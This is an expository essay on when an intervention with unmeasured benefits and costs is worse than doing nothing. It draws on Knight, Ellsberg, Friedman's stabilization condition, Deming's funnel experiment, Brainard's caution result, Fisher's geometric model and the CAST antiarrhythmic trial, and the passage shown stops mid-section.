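# When an intervention with unknown benefits and costs is worse than doing nothing

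## The decision problem: benefit and cost both unmeasured

An intervention is a deliberate change that the decision-maker could choose not to make, such as introducing a new drug, imposing a tax, releasing a predator to control a pest, or adding a chemical to the water supply. People usually decide whether to intervene by estimating the benefit and the harm and comparing them. This method fails when nobody can estimate either. Many people then follow the maxim "leave well alone". There is a reasonable argument for it, that intervening without knowing the effects can make things worse, but the strength of that argument depends on what "can" means.

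### The net effect

Let B be the benefit of an intervention and C its cost, in the same unit. The net effect is N = B − C. Both B and C are defined relative to the status quo, meaning what would happen without the intervention, which may differ a good deal from how things were beforehand. If a city's pipes are corroding, a treatment that only keeps the water as clean as it is today has a positive benefit, because the water would otherwise get worse. The cost includes every way the intervention leaves people worse off, such as side effects as well as the money spent.

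With full knowledge, the choice depends only on the sign of N. The economist Charles Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, sets this out for a planner who divides a population between two treatments. Let α be average welfare if everyone gets the old treatment, and β if everyone gets the new one. If a fraction δ gets the new one, average welfare is α + (β − α)δ. This is linear in δ, so the planner should give everyone the new treatment if β − α is positive and nobody if it is negative. If the old treatment is the status quo, β − α is the net effect, N. The decision is the same whether N is 1 or 90. The size of N matters only when its sign is in doubt, because it then determines how much welfare a wrong choice loses.

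Suppose a company offers a city an untested water additive that might prevent some illness and might cause some. The benefit is between 0 and 100 units, since the additive cannot prevent more illness than there is, and the city's engineers estimate that the cost is also between 0 and 100. The net benefit, N, is therefore between −100 (no benefit, full cost) and 100 (full benefit, no cost), and the city has no information about where in that range it falls.

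### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

A quantity is unmeasured when no data and no trusted model give an estimate of it, though people may still know bounds, as the city does. This covers quite different states of knowledge. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction by contrasting roulette with the price of copper twenty years ahead. Later writers divided unmeasurable uncertainty further, but their labels do not agree. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, quotes a standard textbook that uses "uncertainty" for a complete lack of probabilities. Hansson calls that "ignorance" and keeps "uncertainty" for partial knowledge.

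Three terms are enough. Risk is the roulette wheel: the possible outcomes have known probabilities.

A decision involves ambiguity when the evidence narrows the net effect to a range but does not show where in that range it lies. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A bet that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn is worth between $0 and about $67 on average. If the ticket costs $20, the average net effect is between −$20 and about $47, so the evidence does not show whether to buy it.

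People treat such a range differently from a known probability in the middle of it. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred a chance to win $100 if red was drawn to the same prize if black was drawn. They also preferred to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" for $100. No set of probabilities fits both answers. The first implies that the chance of black is below one third and the second implies the same of yellow, yet black and yellow together make up two thirds of the urn. The statistician Leonard Savage was among those who persisted in giving such answers, even though his own axioms of rational choice rule them out.

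In a decision under ignorance, the decision maker knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. In *Decisions under ignorance*, Martin Peterson gives the example of Jane, who must choose between a hamburger and monkfish in a newly opened bistro. She knows that the monkfish will be good if the chef is first-class and disappointing if not, but she knows too little about the bistro to assign a probability to either.

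The additive is a case of ignorance as long as the city has only the list of possible outcomes. If a laboratory trial showed that the benefit was at least 30, the case would become one of ambiguity, with N between −70 and 100. If a second trial then showed that the cost was at most 20, N would be at least 10, and the city could decide without knowing exactly how much good the additive would do.

A position worse than ignorance is one in which nobody has a complete list of what might happen, which Hansson discusses under the heading of unknown possibilities. An untested chemical probably belongs in this category. The example rules out this difficulty by assuming limits of 0 and 100, so the city's decision is easier than it would be in practice.

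The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does not accept that ignorance like Jane's ever occurs. He holds that any minimally rational agent can always assign probabilities, because there is no good way to make decisions without them. Since this argument is about what a decision-maker needs, it gives the city a reason to write down some probabilities but no reason to think they carry information about the additive.

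### Unmeasured, zero and small

An unmeasured quantity is easily treated as zero, because a blank cell in a table adds nothing to the total. In January 2026, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on stationary combustion turbines. One reason it gave, quoted in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, was that earlier analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision".

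Lisa Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, replies that leaving the values out gives a false impression that they are zero. She illustrates this with a different, larger rule, the national air quality standard for particles. EPA's central estimates were that in 2032 the rule would have about $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits. Counting those benefits as zero turns a net gain of over $21 billion into a net loss of about $590 million.

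The agency's answer, in a statement that Carrier Management (2026) printed, was that declining to put a money value on health effects is not the same as declining to consider them. That may well be true of what officials discuss, but it is no help to anyone reading the sum. EPA does have a point about precision, since a single figure can mislead too. But the cure for a falsely precise figure is a range, which is what Robinson recommends, and a blank that readers take for zero is more falsely precise than the figure it replaced. (The case is not a pure one. Estimates existed, and the quarrel is over whether to trust them.)

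The effect is stronger for the additive, because both its benefit and its harm are unmeasured. If the city enters 0 for the benefit, then N = −C, which can never be positive, and if it enters 0 for the harm, then N = B, which can never be negative. Either way, the city's choice of where to enter 0 determines the answer before anyone has studied the additive.

A claim that a benefit or cost is small, like a claim that it is zero, needs evidence, in this case evidence that sets a low upper limit. For example, the dose of a chemical might be far below what people already drink without ill effect. The fact that nobody has found harm from a chemical is weak evidence if nobody has looked.

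### A prior for the additive

A decision-maker can supply the missing probabilities with a prior, the probability distribution they start from before new evidence arrives. They can then calculate each option's expected value, which is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Hansson illustrates the calculation with an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 15 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 18 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. With a 10% chance of rain, leaving it has an expected value of 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which beats 15. With the same payoffs but a 50% chance of rain, the expected value of leaving it drops to 9, so one should take the umbrella.

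For the additive, the simplest prior takes B and C to be independent and uniform, so that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each then has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100²/12, or about 833. It follows that:

- the mean of N is 50 − 50 = 0;
- the variance of N is 833 + 833, or about 1,667, so its standard deviation is about 40.8;
- the chance that N is below 0 is one half.

The distribution of N is a triangle that peaks at 0 and falls to zero at −100 and 100. The chance of a net loss greater than 50 is one in eight, as is the chance of a net gain greater than 50. When the additive does harm on balance, the average net loss is about 33, the same size as the average net gain when it does good.

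If B and C were not independent, the standard deviation of N would change but its mean would stay at 0. A potent chemical, for example, might do a lot of good and a lot of harm together, which would make B and C positively correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard deviation to about 29, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to 50.

Assuming uniform probabilities matters a great deal, and the assumption does not follow from ignorance. Its traditional defence is the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns events equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. Hansson objects that the result depends on how one divides up the cases. If the cases are "rain" and "no rain", the probability of a dry day is one half, but splitting rain into "a little" and "a lot" lowers it to one third.

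The additive has the same problem. Suppose that its cost equals the square of the concentration of some by-product, and that the concentration lies somewhere from 0 to 10. The cost still ranges from 0 to 100, and the city knows no more about the concentration than it did about the cost. But a uniform prior on the concentration gives a mean cost of about 33 instead of 50, which raises the mean of N to about 17 and lowers the chance of harm to one third.

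The philosopher Aldo Filomeno argues in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities* that someone who knows only the list of possibilities should suspend judgment, and that even assigning them equal probabilities assumes too much. If treasure lies in one of ten chests, he allows only more confidence in a larger group of chests than in a smaller one. If we count the additive's outcomes in whole units, there are 10,201 combinations of B and C, of which 5,050 are harmful on balance, 5,050 are beneficial and 101 are neutral. Filomeno's principle does not rank the harmful and beneficial groups, because they are the same size. On his view, ignorance does not even imply that harm and benefit are equally likely. The uniform prior is an extra assumption, useful because it treats benefit and cost alike and makes the arithmetic easy.

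### Three claims that people run together

Warnings against acting blind tend to slide between three claims:

1. The intervention may turn out worse than no action: N below 0 is possible.
2. The intervention is worse than no action in expectation: the mean of N is below 0.
3. The decision-maker ought not to choose the intervention.

The additive may turn out worse than doing nothing, but this is a very weak claim because it is true of almost any medicine. Since N may be positive, doing nothing may also turn out worse than using the additive.

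Under the symmetric prior, the additive has an expected net effect of 0. Doing nothing also has a net effect of 0, by definition, so the additive is not worse in expectation. Manski notes that when expected welfare is the same under both treatments, a planner who maximizes it is indifferent between treating everybody, nobody or any fraction in between. This assumes a linear payoff, meaning that a loss of 40 exactly offsets an equally likely gain of 40. If the city declines to adopt a prior, N has no mean, so no claim about its expectation can be true.

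To conclude that the city should refuse the additive, we also need a rule for choosing, and that rule need not follow expected value. Hansson gives the case of a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would then have a 0.9 chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 chance of death. Venting would cause ten expected deaths, compared with 0.9 for sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him in, because it would be unfair to him. A rule can also depart from expected value by being more cautious. A city that considered only the worst case would reject the additive even if its mean net effect were 17, because −100 would still be possible.

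If we know neither the benefits nor the costs of an intervention, we can conclude only that it might do harm. An even chance of harm is not a reason to refuse it when the chance of doing good is also even.

A little information can break the tie. Suppose the city learns that the dosing equipment alone costs 10 units, so C lies between 10 and 100. With a uniform prior over that interval, the mean cost is 55 and the mean of N is −5. A city that goes by expected value should then decline, but only because of what it knows about the equipment.

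Other facts could also make an untested intervention worse than doing nothing. If a loss of 80 hurts more than twice as much as a loss of 40, a wide spread of outcomes around zero is worse than a certain zero, provided the status quo really is that steady, which is open to doubt. Untested changes may tend to do harm if the system already works well and most changes would make it worse. If the people who adopt interventions tend to overrate them, the ones they adopt will be worse than the ones on offer. If an additive stays in the pipes for decades, the city loses the option to stop. And if the city can test the additive first, using it today has to be better than both testing it and doing nothing, which is harder when the test is cheap and informative. Anyone relying on these conditions has to show that they hold in the case at hand, and some of them can favour acting. When a disease is spreading,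 for example, delay may close off later choices.

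## How uninformed corrections add variation

If gains and losses offset each other unit for unit, an even chance of harm leaves the city indifferent to the additive. That changes when variation is itself harmful. Most people prefer steady prices and employment to large swings with the same average, and manufacturers want parts of the same width. Holding such a quantity steady requires repeated interventions, each of which moves it. If the interventions don't match the disturbances well enough, they make the swings bigger. Economists worked out how good the match has to be while debating whether governments should try to smooth booms and recessions.

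### Friedman's condition

Milton Friedman gave the condition in a 1953 essay, *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability*. Let X be national income in some period if the government makes no attempt to stabilize it, and let Y be the amount that policy adds or subtracts, so that actual income is X + Y. Write σx and σy for their standard deviations and r for the correlation between them. The variance of actual income is then

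σx² + σy² + 2rσxσy.

Without the policy, the variance would be σx². The policy reduces it only if σy² + 2rσxσy is below zero, that is, if

r < −σy/(2σx).

Any policy with a negative r counteracts the disturbances on average, but it therefore reduces overall variation only if r is negative enough to make up for σy², the variation that the policy itself adds.

Suppose σx is 10 and σy is 6, which puts the threshold for r at −0.3. If r = 0, the variance rises from 100 to 136 and the standard deviation from 10 to 11.7. If r = −0.2, the policy pushes in the right direction more often than not, but the standard deviation still rises to 10.6. If r = −0.6, it falls to 8.

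A government with no information about X has r = 0, because its choices are unrelated to the disturbances it wants to offset. It will push the right way about as often as the wrong way, but the wrong pushes add more variation than the right ones remove. Suppose income is always either 10 above normal or 10 below, and the government always pushes by 10. A push in the right direction removes the deviation, while a push in the wrong direction doubles it to 20. If the government is right with probability p, the average squared deviation is 400(1 − p), compared with 100 if it does nothing. The government therefore has to be right three times in four to break even, and one that is right 70% of the time makes income less stable.

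A weaker policy can reduce variation with less accurate information. Let σx be the standard deviation of the fluctuations without the policy, σy that of the policy's effects, and r the correlation between the two. For a given negative r, the variance of the total is smallest when σy = −rσx, and a policy twice that size leaves the variance unchanged. If σx is 10 and r is −0.2, the best policy has a standard deviation of 2 and lowers the total's standard deviation to 9.8, while a policy with a standard deviation of 4 leaves it at 10. Poor information is therefore a reason to do little, and doing nothing is best only if r is zero or positive.

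Friedman thought that real governments would often fail the test. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) describes his argument that a policy has to match the disturbance in both timing and size, and that monetary policy acts with long and variable lags. The authorities take time to respond, and the change in money growth takes more time to affect the economy. A stimulus meant for a recession may arrive during the next boom, which makes r positive. Friedman concluded that the money supply should grow at a fixed rate whatever the economy was doing. *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* argues that he later played down the formal analysis in favour of a looser, empirical case for such rules.

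The evidence on whether governments did better than the fixed rule would have is mixed, even in the account by Bordo and Schwartz, who favour the rule. Friedman found that it would have beaten the actual policy of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, between the world wars. For the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s, most studies found that actual policy did better than money growth of 3 or 4% a year would have. A later study of nine industrial countries, covering the late 1960s to the late 1970s, again found that the rule would have done better. All of these studies compare a real economy with a simulated one, so their results depend on how accurate the simulation is.

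Checking whether governments spent more when income was low does not reveal r, as Peston (1972) showed in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*. The r in Friedman's formula is the policy's correlation with X, income as it would have been without the policy, which nobody observes. The records contain only actual income, X + Y. In the example with r = −0.6, a policy of exactly the right size (σy = 6) has zero correlation with actual income, so it looks irrelevant. A somewhat excessive policy (σy = 8) still reduces the variance from 100 to 68, but its correlation with actual income is about +0.24, so it looks as if it fed the booms. Estimating r requires a model of the economy without the policy, and a government acting in ignorance lacks one.

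### The funnel experiment

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who advised manufacturers on quality, taught a similar lesson with a funnel. Someone drops marbles through it at a target on a table, and they scatter around the point below the spout. Reshef, in *The Funnel Experiment*, sets out Deming's four rules for what to do after each drop:

1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. Measure how far the marble landed from the target, and move the funnel by that distance in the opposite direction from where it now stands.
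3. Move the funnel by that distance in the opposite direction, but starting from the target. If the marble landed 3 inches to the right, put the funnel 3 inches left of the target.
4. Put the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed.

Reshef reprints a run of 15 drops in which Deming applied the same random errors under each rule. The table gives the average squared distance from the target in that run and the theoretical variance when the errors are independent with variance σ².

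| Rule | Average squared distance, 15 drops | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave it alone | 7.6 | σ² |
| 2. Correct from the last position | 20.7 | 2σ² |
| 3. Correct from the target | 84.7 | grows by σ² with each drop |
| 4. Follow the last marble | 17.8 | grows by σ² with each drop |

The proof for rule 2 is short. Measure positions from the target, so that the target is at 0. Let Fₙ be the position of the funnel at drop n and eₙ the chance error, so the marble lands at Fₙ + eₙ. The operator then moves the funnel to Fₙ − (Fₙ + eₙ) = −eₙ. The next marble lands at eₙ₊₁ − eₙ, and since the two errors are independent, its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². This is Friedman's formula with r = 0 and a correction as large as the disturbance. (Deming's run did worse than double because its errors happened to alternate, with a 5 followed by a −5, for example.)

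Under rule 3, each marble lands at the last position with its sign reversed, plus a new error, so the marbles swing from side to side in ever wider arcs. Under rule 4, each marble lands at the last position plus a new error, so the marbles wander off. Peston notes that economists use "destabilizing" both for a policy that raises the variance of a stable system and for one that makes a stable system unstable. Rule 2 is destabilizing only in the first, milder sense, because it doubles the variance but doesn't make it keep growing.

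The operator in this experiment knows exactly what moving the funnel does, but he cannot predict the next error from the last one. Deming called such adjustments tampering. Reshef's everyday examples of rule 2 include reacting to a single customer's complaint. Making a stable process less variable requires changing the process itself, for instance by lowering the funnel.

Smaller corrections add less variance, but any correction makes a stable process worse. If the operator corrects only a fraction g of each miss, the variance settles at 2σ²/(2 − g). Correcting a fifth of each miss raises the variance by 11%, compared with 100% for correcting the whole miss.

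Many processes, however, are not stable in this way. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts that active control sometimes increases variance but replies that this is uncommon in the continuous process industries, such as chemicals, where engineers have used active control with excellent results for decades. Suppose that the chance error has a variance of 1 and that someone keeps nudging the table, so that the aim drifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 per drop. Leaving the funnel alone now gives a variance of 26 after a hundred drops, and the variance keeps rising. Rule 2 holds it at 2.25 indefinitely, and correcting about 40% of each miss lowers it to 1.64. Correction helps here because the last miss partly predicts where the next marble will land, so a correction based on it is no longer uninformed.

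Corrections can reduce variance even when the aim does not drift without limit. In the simplest version of Peston's model, a fraction a of each deviation carries over into the next period, and the policymaker can offset it. Correcting the whole of the last deviation reduces the variance if a is above one half and raises it if a is below. With a = 0.8, the variance falls from 2.78 times that of the fresh shocks to 1.04 times. With a = 0.3, the variance rises from 1.10 times to 1.96. The best correction offsets only the fraction a that would have carried over.

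Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, used a model of this kind to test Friedman's argument about lags. With no persistence, the best policy was to do nothing, as in the funnel. With positive persistence, weak corrections always did better than doing nothing, however long and variable the lags. The best corrections were weaker when lags were more variable, but stronger when lags were longer. This undermines about half of Friedman's case. However, the model assumes that the policymaker knows which direction counts as a correction, which someone dealing with an untested intervention may not know.

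### Curved losses

When there is a target, a wider spread of outcomes is worse because overshooting and undershooting both do harm. The additive has no target. The city always wants a higher net effect, so a gain can make up for a loss. A wide spread counts against the additive only if each further unit lost hurts the city more than the one before.

Suppose the city values a net effect of N at N − N²/400. A loss of 80 lowers its utility by 96, while a gain of 80 raises it by only 64. Under the symmetric prior, N has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1,667, so acting has an expected utility of −1,667/400, or about −4.2, compared with 0 for leaving the water alone. Ignorance is now a reason not to use the additive, but a weak one, because a mean net effect of a little over 4 units would make up for it.

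The comparison also depends on how the additive's effects correlate with other influences on the city's health. If the additive helped most in the years when people were sickest, it could reduce the overall variation, depending on whether Friedman's condition held.

### Brainard's result

Friedman's r reflects ignorance of both the disturbance and the policy's effects. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) studied the second kind of ignorance alone and found that it significantly changes the best policy. Okun's *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) gives a compact derivation.

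A planner expects the economy to miss its target by D without action. Each unit of action moves the economy by k, an uncertain amount with mean m and standard deviation s. The planner takes P units of action. A disturbance u, which averages zero and is independent of k, also moves the economy whatever the planner does. The economy ends up D + kP + u from the target, and the loss is the square of that distance.

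Let f be the fraction of the gap that the planner aims to close, so that P = −fD/m, and let V = s/m, the standard deviation of the effect divided by its mean. Leaving aside the variance of u, which is the same for every choice, the expected loss is

D²[(1 − f)² + f²V²].

The term (1 − f)² comes from the part of the gap that the planner deliberately leaves open, and f²V² comes from not knowing how strongly the action will work. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best fraction:

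f = 1/(1 + V²).

In Okun's example, V is one half and the planner should aim to close four-fifths of the gap. Aiming to close the whole gap would bring the economy nearer to the target on average, but the added risk would outweigh that benefit.

Doing nothing means f = 0 and an expected loss of D². An action is worse than that when (1 − f)² + f²V² is greater than 1, which simplifies to

f > 2/(1 + V²).

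The break-even size is twice the best size, as in Friedman's formula. A planner who aims to close the whole gap does worse than one who does nothing when V is above 1.

| V | Best fraction to aim for | Fraction above which acting is worse than nothing | Loss with the best fraction (nothing = 1) | Loss when aiming to close the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
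| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 9.00 |

If the uncertainty about k follows a bell curve, V = 1 means the action has an 84% chance of working in the intended direction, so it is not extreme ignorance. Even so, trying to close the whole gap is no better than leaving it. With V = 2, the action still has a 69% chance of working in the intended direction, but trying to close the whole gap is four times as bad as doing nothing.

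If the mean effect is zero, the planner has no idea which way the action will push. The expected loss, again without the variance of u, is D² + s²P², so any action increases the expected loss by an amount that grows with the square of its size. This is the clearest sense in which acting blind is worse than doing nothing, and it requires a curved loss, a symmetric prior on the effect, and an effect that is independent of the disturbance. Without a prior, the planner cannot calculate V or m, and Okun saw no presumption in favour of steady settings under complete ignorance.

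Uncertainty about what a policy does calls for a smaller intervention, but uncertainty about where the economy is heading does not. The variance of u drops out of the choice of f, so a planner with a vague but unbiased forecast should act on it as if it were certain. Okun explains that a worse forecast makes action less likely to keep the economy near its target, but also increases the danger that inaction will leave it very far off.

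Brainard's formula also assumes that the planner can choose any dose and that setting up a policy takes no money or effort. The best dose reduces the loss by D²/(1 + V²) compared with doing nothing. If V is 3, that is only a tenth of the loss, so even a modest amount of money or effort spent on setup can make inaction better. Okun gives the example of tax changes, which take up about the same amount of Congress's time whether they are large or small. A similar problem arises when an intervention comes in only one size. If a country can only release a predator or not, releasing it is worse than doing nothing when that one size is above the break-even fraction.

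A planner with several tools can reduce V by using them together. If two policies each have V = 1 and independent errors, splitting the work equally between them reduces the combined V to about 0.71. The best fraction then rises from a half to two-thirds, and the remaining loss falls from a half to a third. Okun notes that this works as long as the errors are not strongly positively correlated.

Keeping the current setting may not count as zero action. The risk in the formula grows with the distance from the setting whose effects the planner knows best, which Okun observes may be a different one. His example is a government budget that has averaged a surplus of 1% of national output but is now in deficit by 1%. If the evidence comes from periods of surplus, the planner knows the effects of a 1% surplus best, and keeping the deficit adds risk.

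### How much caution, and when it backfires

Central bankers readily took up the idea. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, quotes the advice of Alan Blinder, an economist and central banker, to work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". An article from the Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, comparing this approach to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine when its strength is uncertain.

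Okun, who favoured active policy, thought uncertainty about a policy's effects generally justified only a small step towards inaction. Under Brainard's rule, the policymaker always responds to an expected gap, unless the mean effect is zero, and usually does enough to close most of it, which happens when V is below 1. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reports that when Estrella and Mishkin allowed for uncertainty about every coefficient of a small economic model, the policy response shrank by only 2.5%. In Brainard's formula, that corresponds to a V of about 0.16. Not every model gives such a small figure. The same review cites work by Sack in which this kind of uncertainty explained a considerable part of the Federal Reserve's habit of changing interest rates gradually.

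These estimates are for one of the most heavily studied policy instruments in the world and do not carry over to an untested one. They also depend on the quality of the data. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that Brainard's model requires past changes in the policy to be as good as random. If governments mostly used the policy when they expected economic trouble, its estimated effect may be biased. A small standard error would then make V look lower than it is.

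*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reaches an extreme version of Brainard's conclusion. It looks for the rule that minimizes the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. When there are several policy instruments and several targets, and only noisy estimates of how they are related, the unique answer is to do nothing. For practical use, however, the paper recommends a "cautious rule", which starts from a very vague prior and shrinks the action more when the estimates are noisier. The largest possible regret under this rule is often very close to that of doing nothing, and the rule can gain a great deal when the estimates are good. Applied to monetary policy, it led to a noticeably weaker response than treating the estimates as exact, but often still called for decisive action.

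Söderström found in 2002 that uncertainty can also be a reason to do more. In his model, uncertainty about the immediate effect of policy still leads to caution, as Brainard said, but uncertainty about how long inflation persists can make a stronger response better, because the unknown quantity multiplies the gap instead of the action. Suppose a fraction a of today's gap survives to the next period, where a averages 0.8. If a is certain, the squared gap shrinks to 0.64 of its size. If a has a standard deviation of 0.4, the average squared gap shrinks only to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Leaving a gap open is therefore worse than the average value of a suggests, and closing more of it early removes some of the uncertainty. Whether uncertainty favours restraint depends on whether it concerns the intervention or the problem the intervention is meant to solve.

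Concern for the worst case does not always favour restraint either. The Banque de France article describes a 2002 paper by Giannoni that ranked strategies by their worst outcomes for inflation and unemployment, and the least bad one was to act aggressively. Other models of the same type favour caution. *Cautious Monetary Policy* (Ferrara, 2025) cites work by Tetlow and von zur Muehlen in which the best policy is more or less aggressive depending on which features of the economy the policymaker may have wrong, so planning for the worst case gives little guidance until someone specifies what that case is.

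Dupraz and colleagues raised a different objection in 2023, which the Banque de France article explains. They argued that people may anticipate the central bank's caution. Suppose a shock would raise inflation by 1 percentage point, and the bank aims to close four-fifths of any gap. If nobody anticipates this, inflation ends up 0.2 points above target. But if firms know the bank's habits and add whatever inflation they expect to their prices, they raise prices further because they expect some inflation to remain. This widens the gap, and the bank again leaves a fifth of it. The gap stops growing at 1.25 points. Four-fifths of that is 1 point, so the bank does as much as it would have done without any caution, and inflation is still 0.25 points too high.

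This is the limiting case, in which expected inflation feeds one for one into prices and the situation arises only once. When people take time to learn about the shock, Dupraz and colleagues find that the bank can start cautiously but must eventually go as far as it would have without the uncertainty. The model is too simplified to show how much harm caution does. The objection also applies only where people adjust to the policymaker's habits, so it doesn't apply to marbles or to the chemistry of a water pipe.

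The Federal Reserve seems to behave as Brainard's followers advise. Ferrara estimated how strongly it changes interest rates in response to inflation and economic activity, and whether the response varies with the general uncertainty of economic forecasts. With three different methods of estimating its policy rule, the response was weaker when uncertainty was higher. Shocks to demand also caused larger swings in inflation and unemployment at such times. Ferrara's explanation for these swings is the central bank's poor information rather than its caution. The bank sees shocks only through noisy signals, and part of any alarming signal is likely to be noise, so responding less is the best it can do. If it reacted fully to every signal, it would make the same mistake as the operator who moves the funnel after every marble.

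## Whether untested interventions tend to do harm

The symmetric prior centres the additive's net effect on zero because the city knows nothing about the additive that favours either harm or benefit. But the city may know something about interventions in general. If most untested changes made things worse, the prior should be centred below zero, and the city would have a reason to refuse the additive even if it weighed gains and losses equally. Evolutionary biology offers a theoretical argument for expecting harm, and researchers in medicine, criminology and software have counted how interventions turned out when tested.

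### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out how often a random mutation would improve an organism. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes his model. An organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and its fitness falls with distance from a single best point. A mutation moves the organism some distance in some direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

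Let n be the number of traits, d the organism's distance from the optimum, and r the length of the step (not Friedman's correlation, which has the same letter). If θ is the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum, the squared distance after the step is

d² + r² − 2rd cos θ.

This is smaller than d² only if cos θ > r/(2d). For a step in a random direction, cos θ averages zero, and when n is large it roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance of an improvement is therefore about

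1 − Φ(r√n/(2d)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 100 traits and a distance of 1, a step of 0.2 helps about 16% of the time and a step of 0.02 about 46%. The table gives the chance for other distances, again with 100 traits.

| Distance from the optimum | Step of 0.02 | Step of 0.1 | Step of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 46% | 31% | 16% |
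| 5 | 49% | 46% | 42% |

A random change is most likely to do harm when it is large and the system is already close to its best state. Quadrupling the number of traits involved lowers the odds of improvement as much as doubling the size of the change. *The diverse effects of phenotypic dominance on hybrid fitness* also makes the point that random changes go in the right direction more often when few traits are involved.

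Fisher's condition has the same mathematical form as Friedman's. If we replace σy with r, σx with d and the correlation with −cos θ, Friedman's requirement that the correlation be below −σy/(2σx) becomes cos θ > r/(2d). A random mutation corresponds to a policy made without information, and on average it adds r² to the squared distance.

The model therefore gives a figure for how far below zero the prior should be centred. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* measures performance as minus half the squared distance from the optimum, so a random step of size r changes it by −r²/2 on average. The standard deviation of the change is about rd/√n, where d is the distance from the optimum and n is the number of traits. With 100 traits and a distance of 1, a step of 0.2 has a mean effect of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the mean is one standard deviation below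 zero. For a step of 0.02, the mean is only a tenth of a standard deviation below zero. A prior centred on zero is thus nearly right for very small changes, even in a well-adjusted system.

### Where the model stops applying

The model assumes a single optimum and that a given change has the same effect on the traits of every organism. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher never specified how common changes of different sizes are. The formula gives the chance that a step of a known size will help, so to conclude that most changes do harm, one also has to know that most changes are large.

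The most important assumption is that the system is close to its optimum. Natural selection is a reason to believe this of a healthy body in its usual surroundings, but not of a seriously ill body, a city's pipes or a tax code. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compared the effects of mutations in influenza virus with and without the antiviral drug oseltamivir, which should move the virus further from its optimum. The most helpful mutation raised fitness by 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it. The average helpful mutation raised it by 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it, although the average with the drug is much less certain.

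The optimum can also move, so a system that has had a long time to adjust may be well adjusted to conditions that no longer hold. In the classical model, organisms with more traits adapt in smaller steps, but *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* found that they adapt in larger steps when the optimum keeps shifting.

Finally, people who design an intervention do not choose its direction at random. Suppose their knowledge raises the average of cos θ from 0 to 0.1 and leaves the scatter unchanged. With 100 traits, a distance of 1 and a step of 0.2, the chance of an improvement rises from 16% to 50%. If they raise the average to 0.2, the chance is 84%. An average of 0.1 corresponds to aiming about 84 degrees away from the right direction, compared with an average of 90 degrees for a random step, so a little relevant knowledge is enough to make improvement as likely as harm.

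But designers may also be confidently wrong, in which case the average of cos θ could be negative. We can't work out from the model how good people's aim is, so we have to look at interventions that somebody eventually tested.

### Two interventions that made things worse

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed them widely because they believed the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial enrolled patients with at least six extra beats an hour who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier.

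The design favored the drugs, because the investigators randomized only patients who had responded to them in an initial trial period (Veeva, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Even so, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They continued with a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths.

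Doctors had found that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, and they had a sensible theory linking this to survival, but nobody had measured whether the drugs affected survival.

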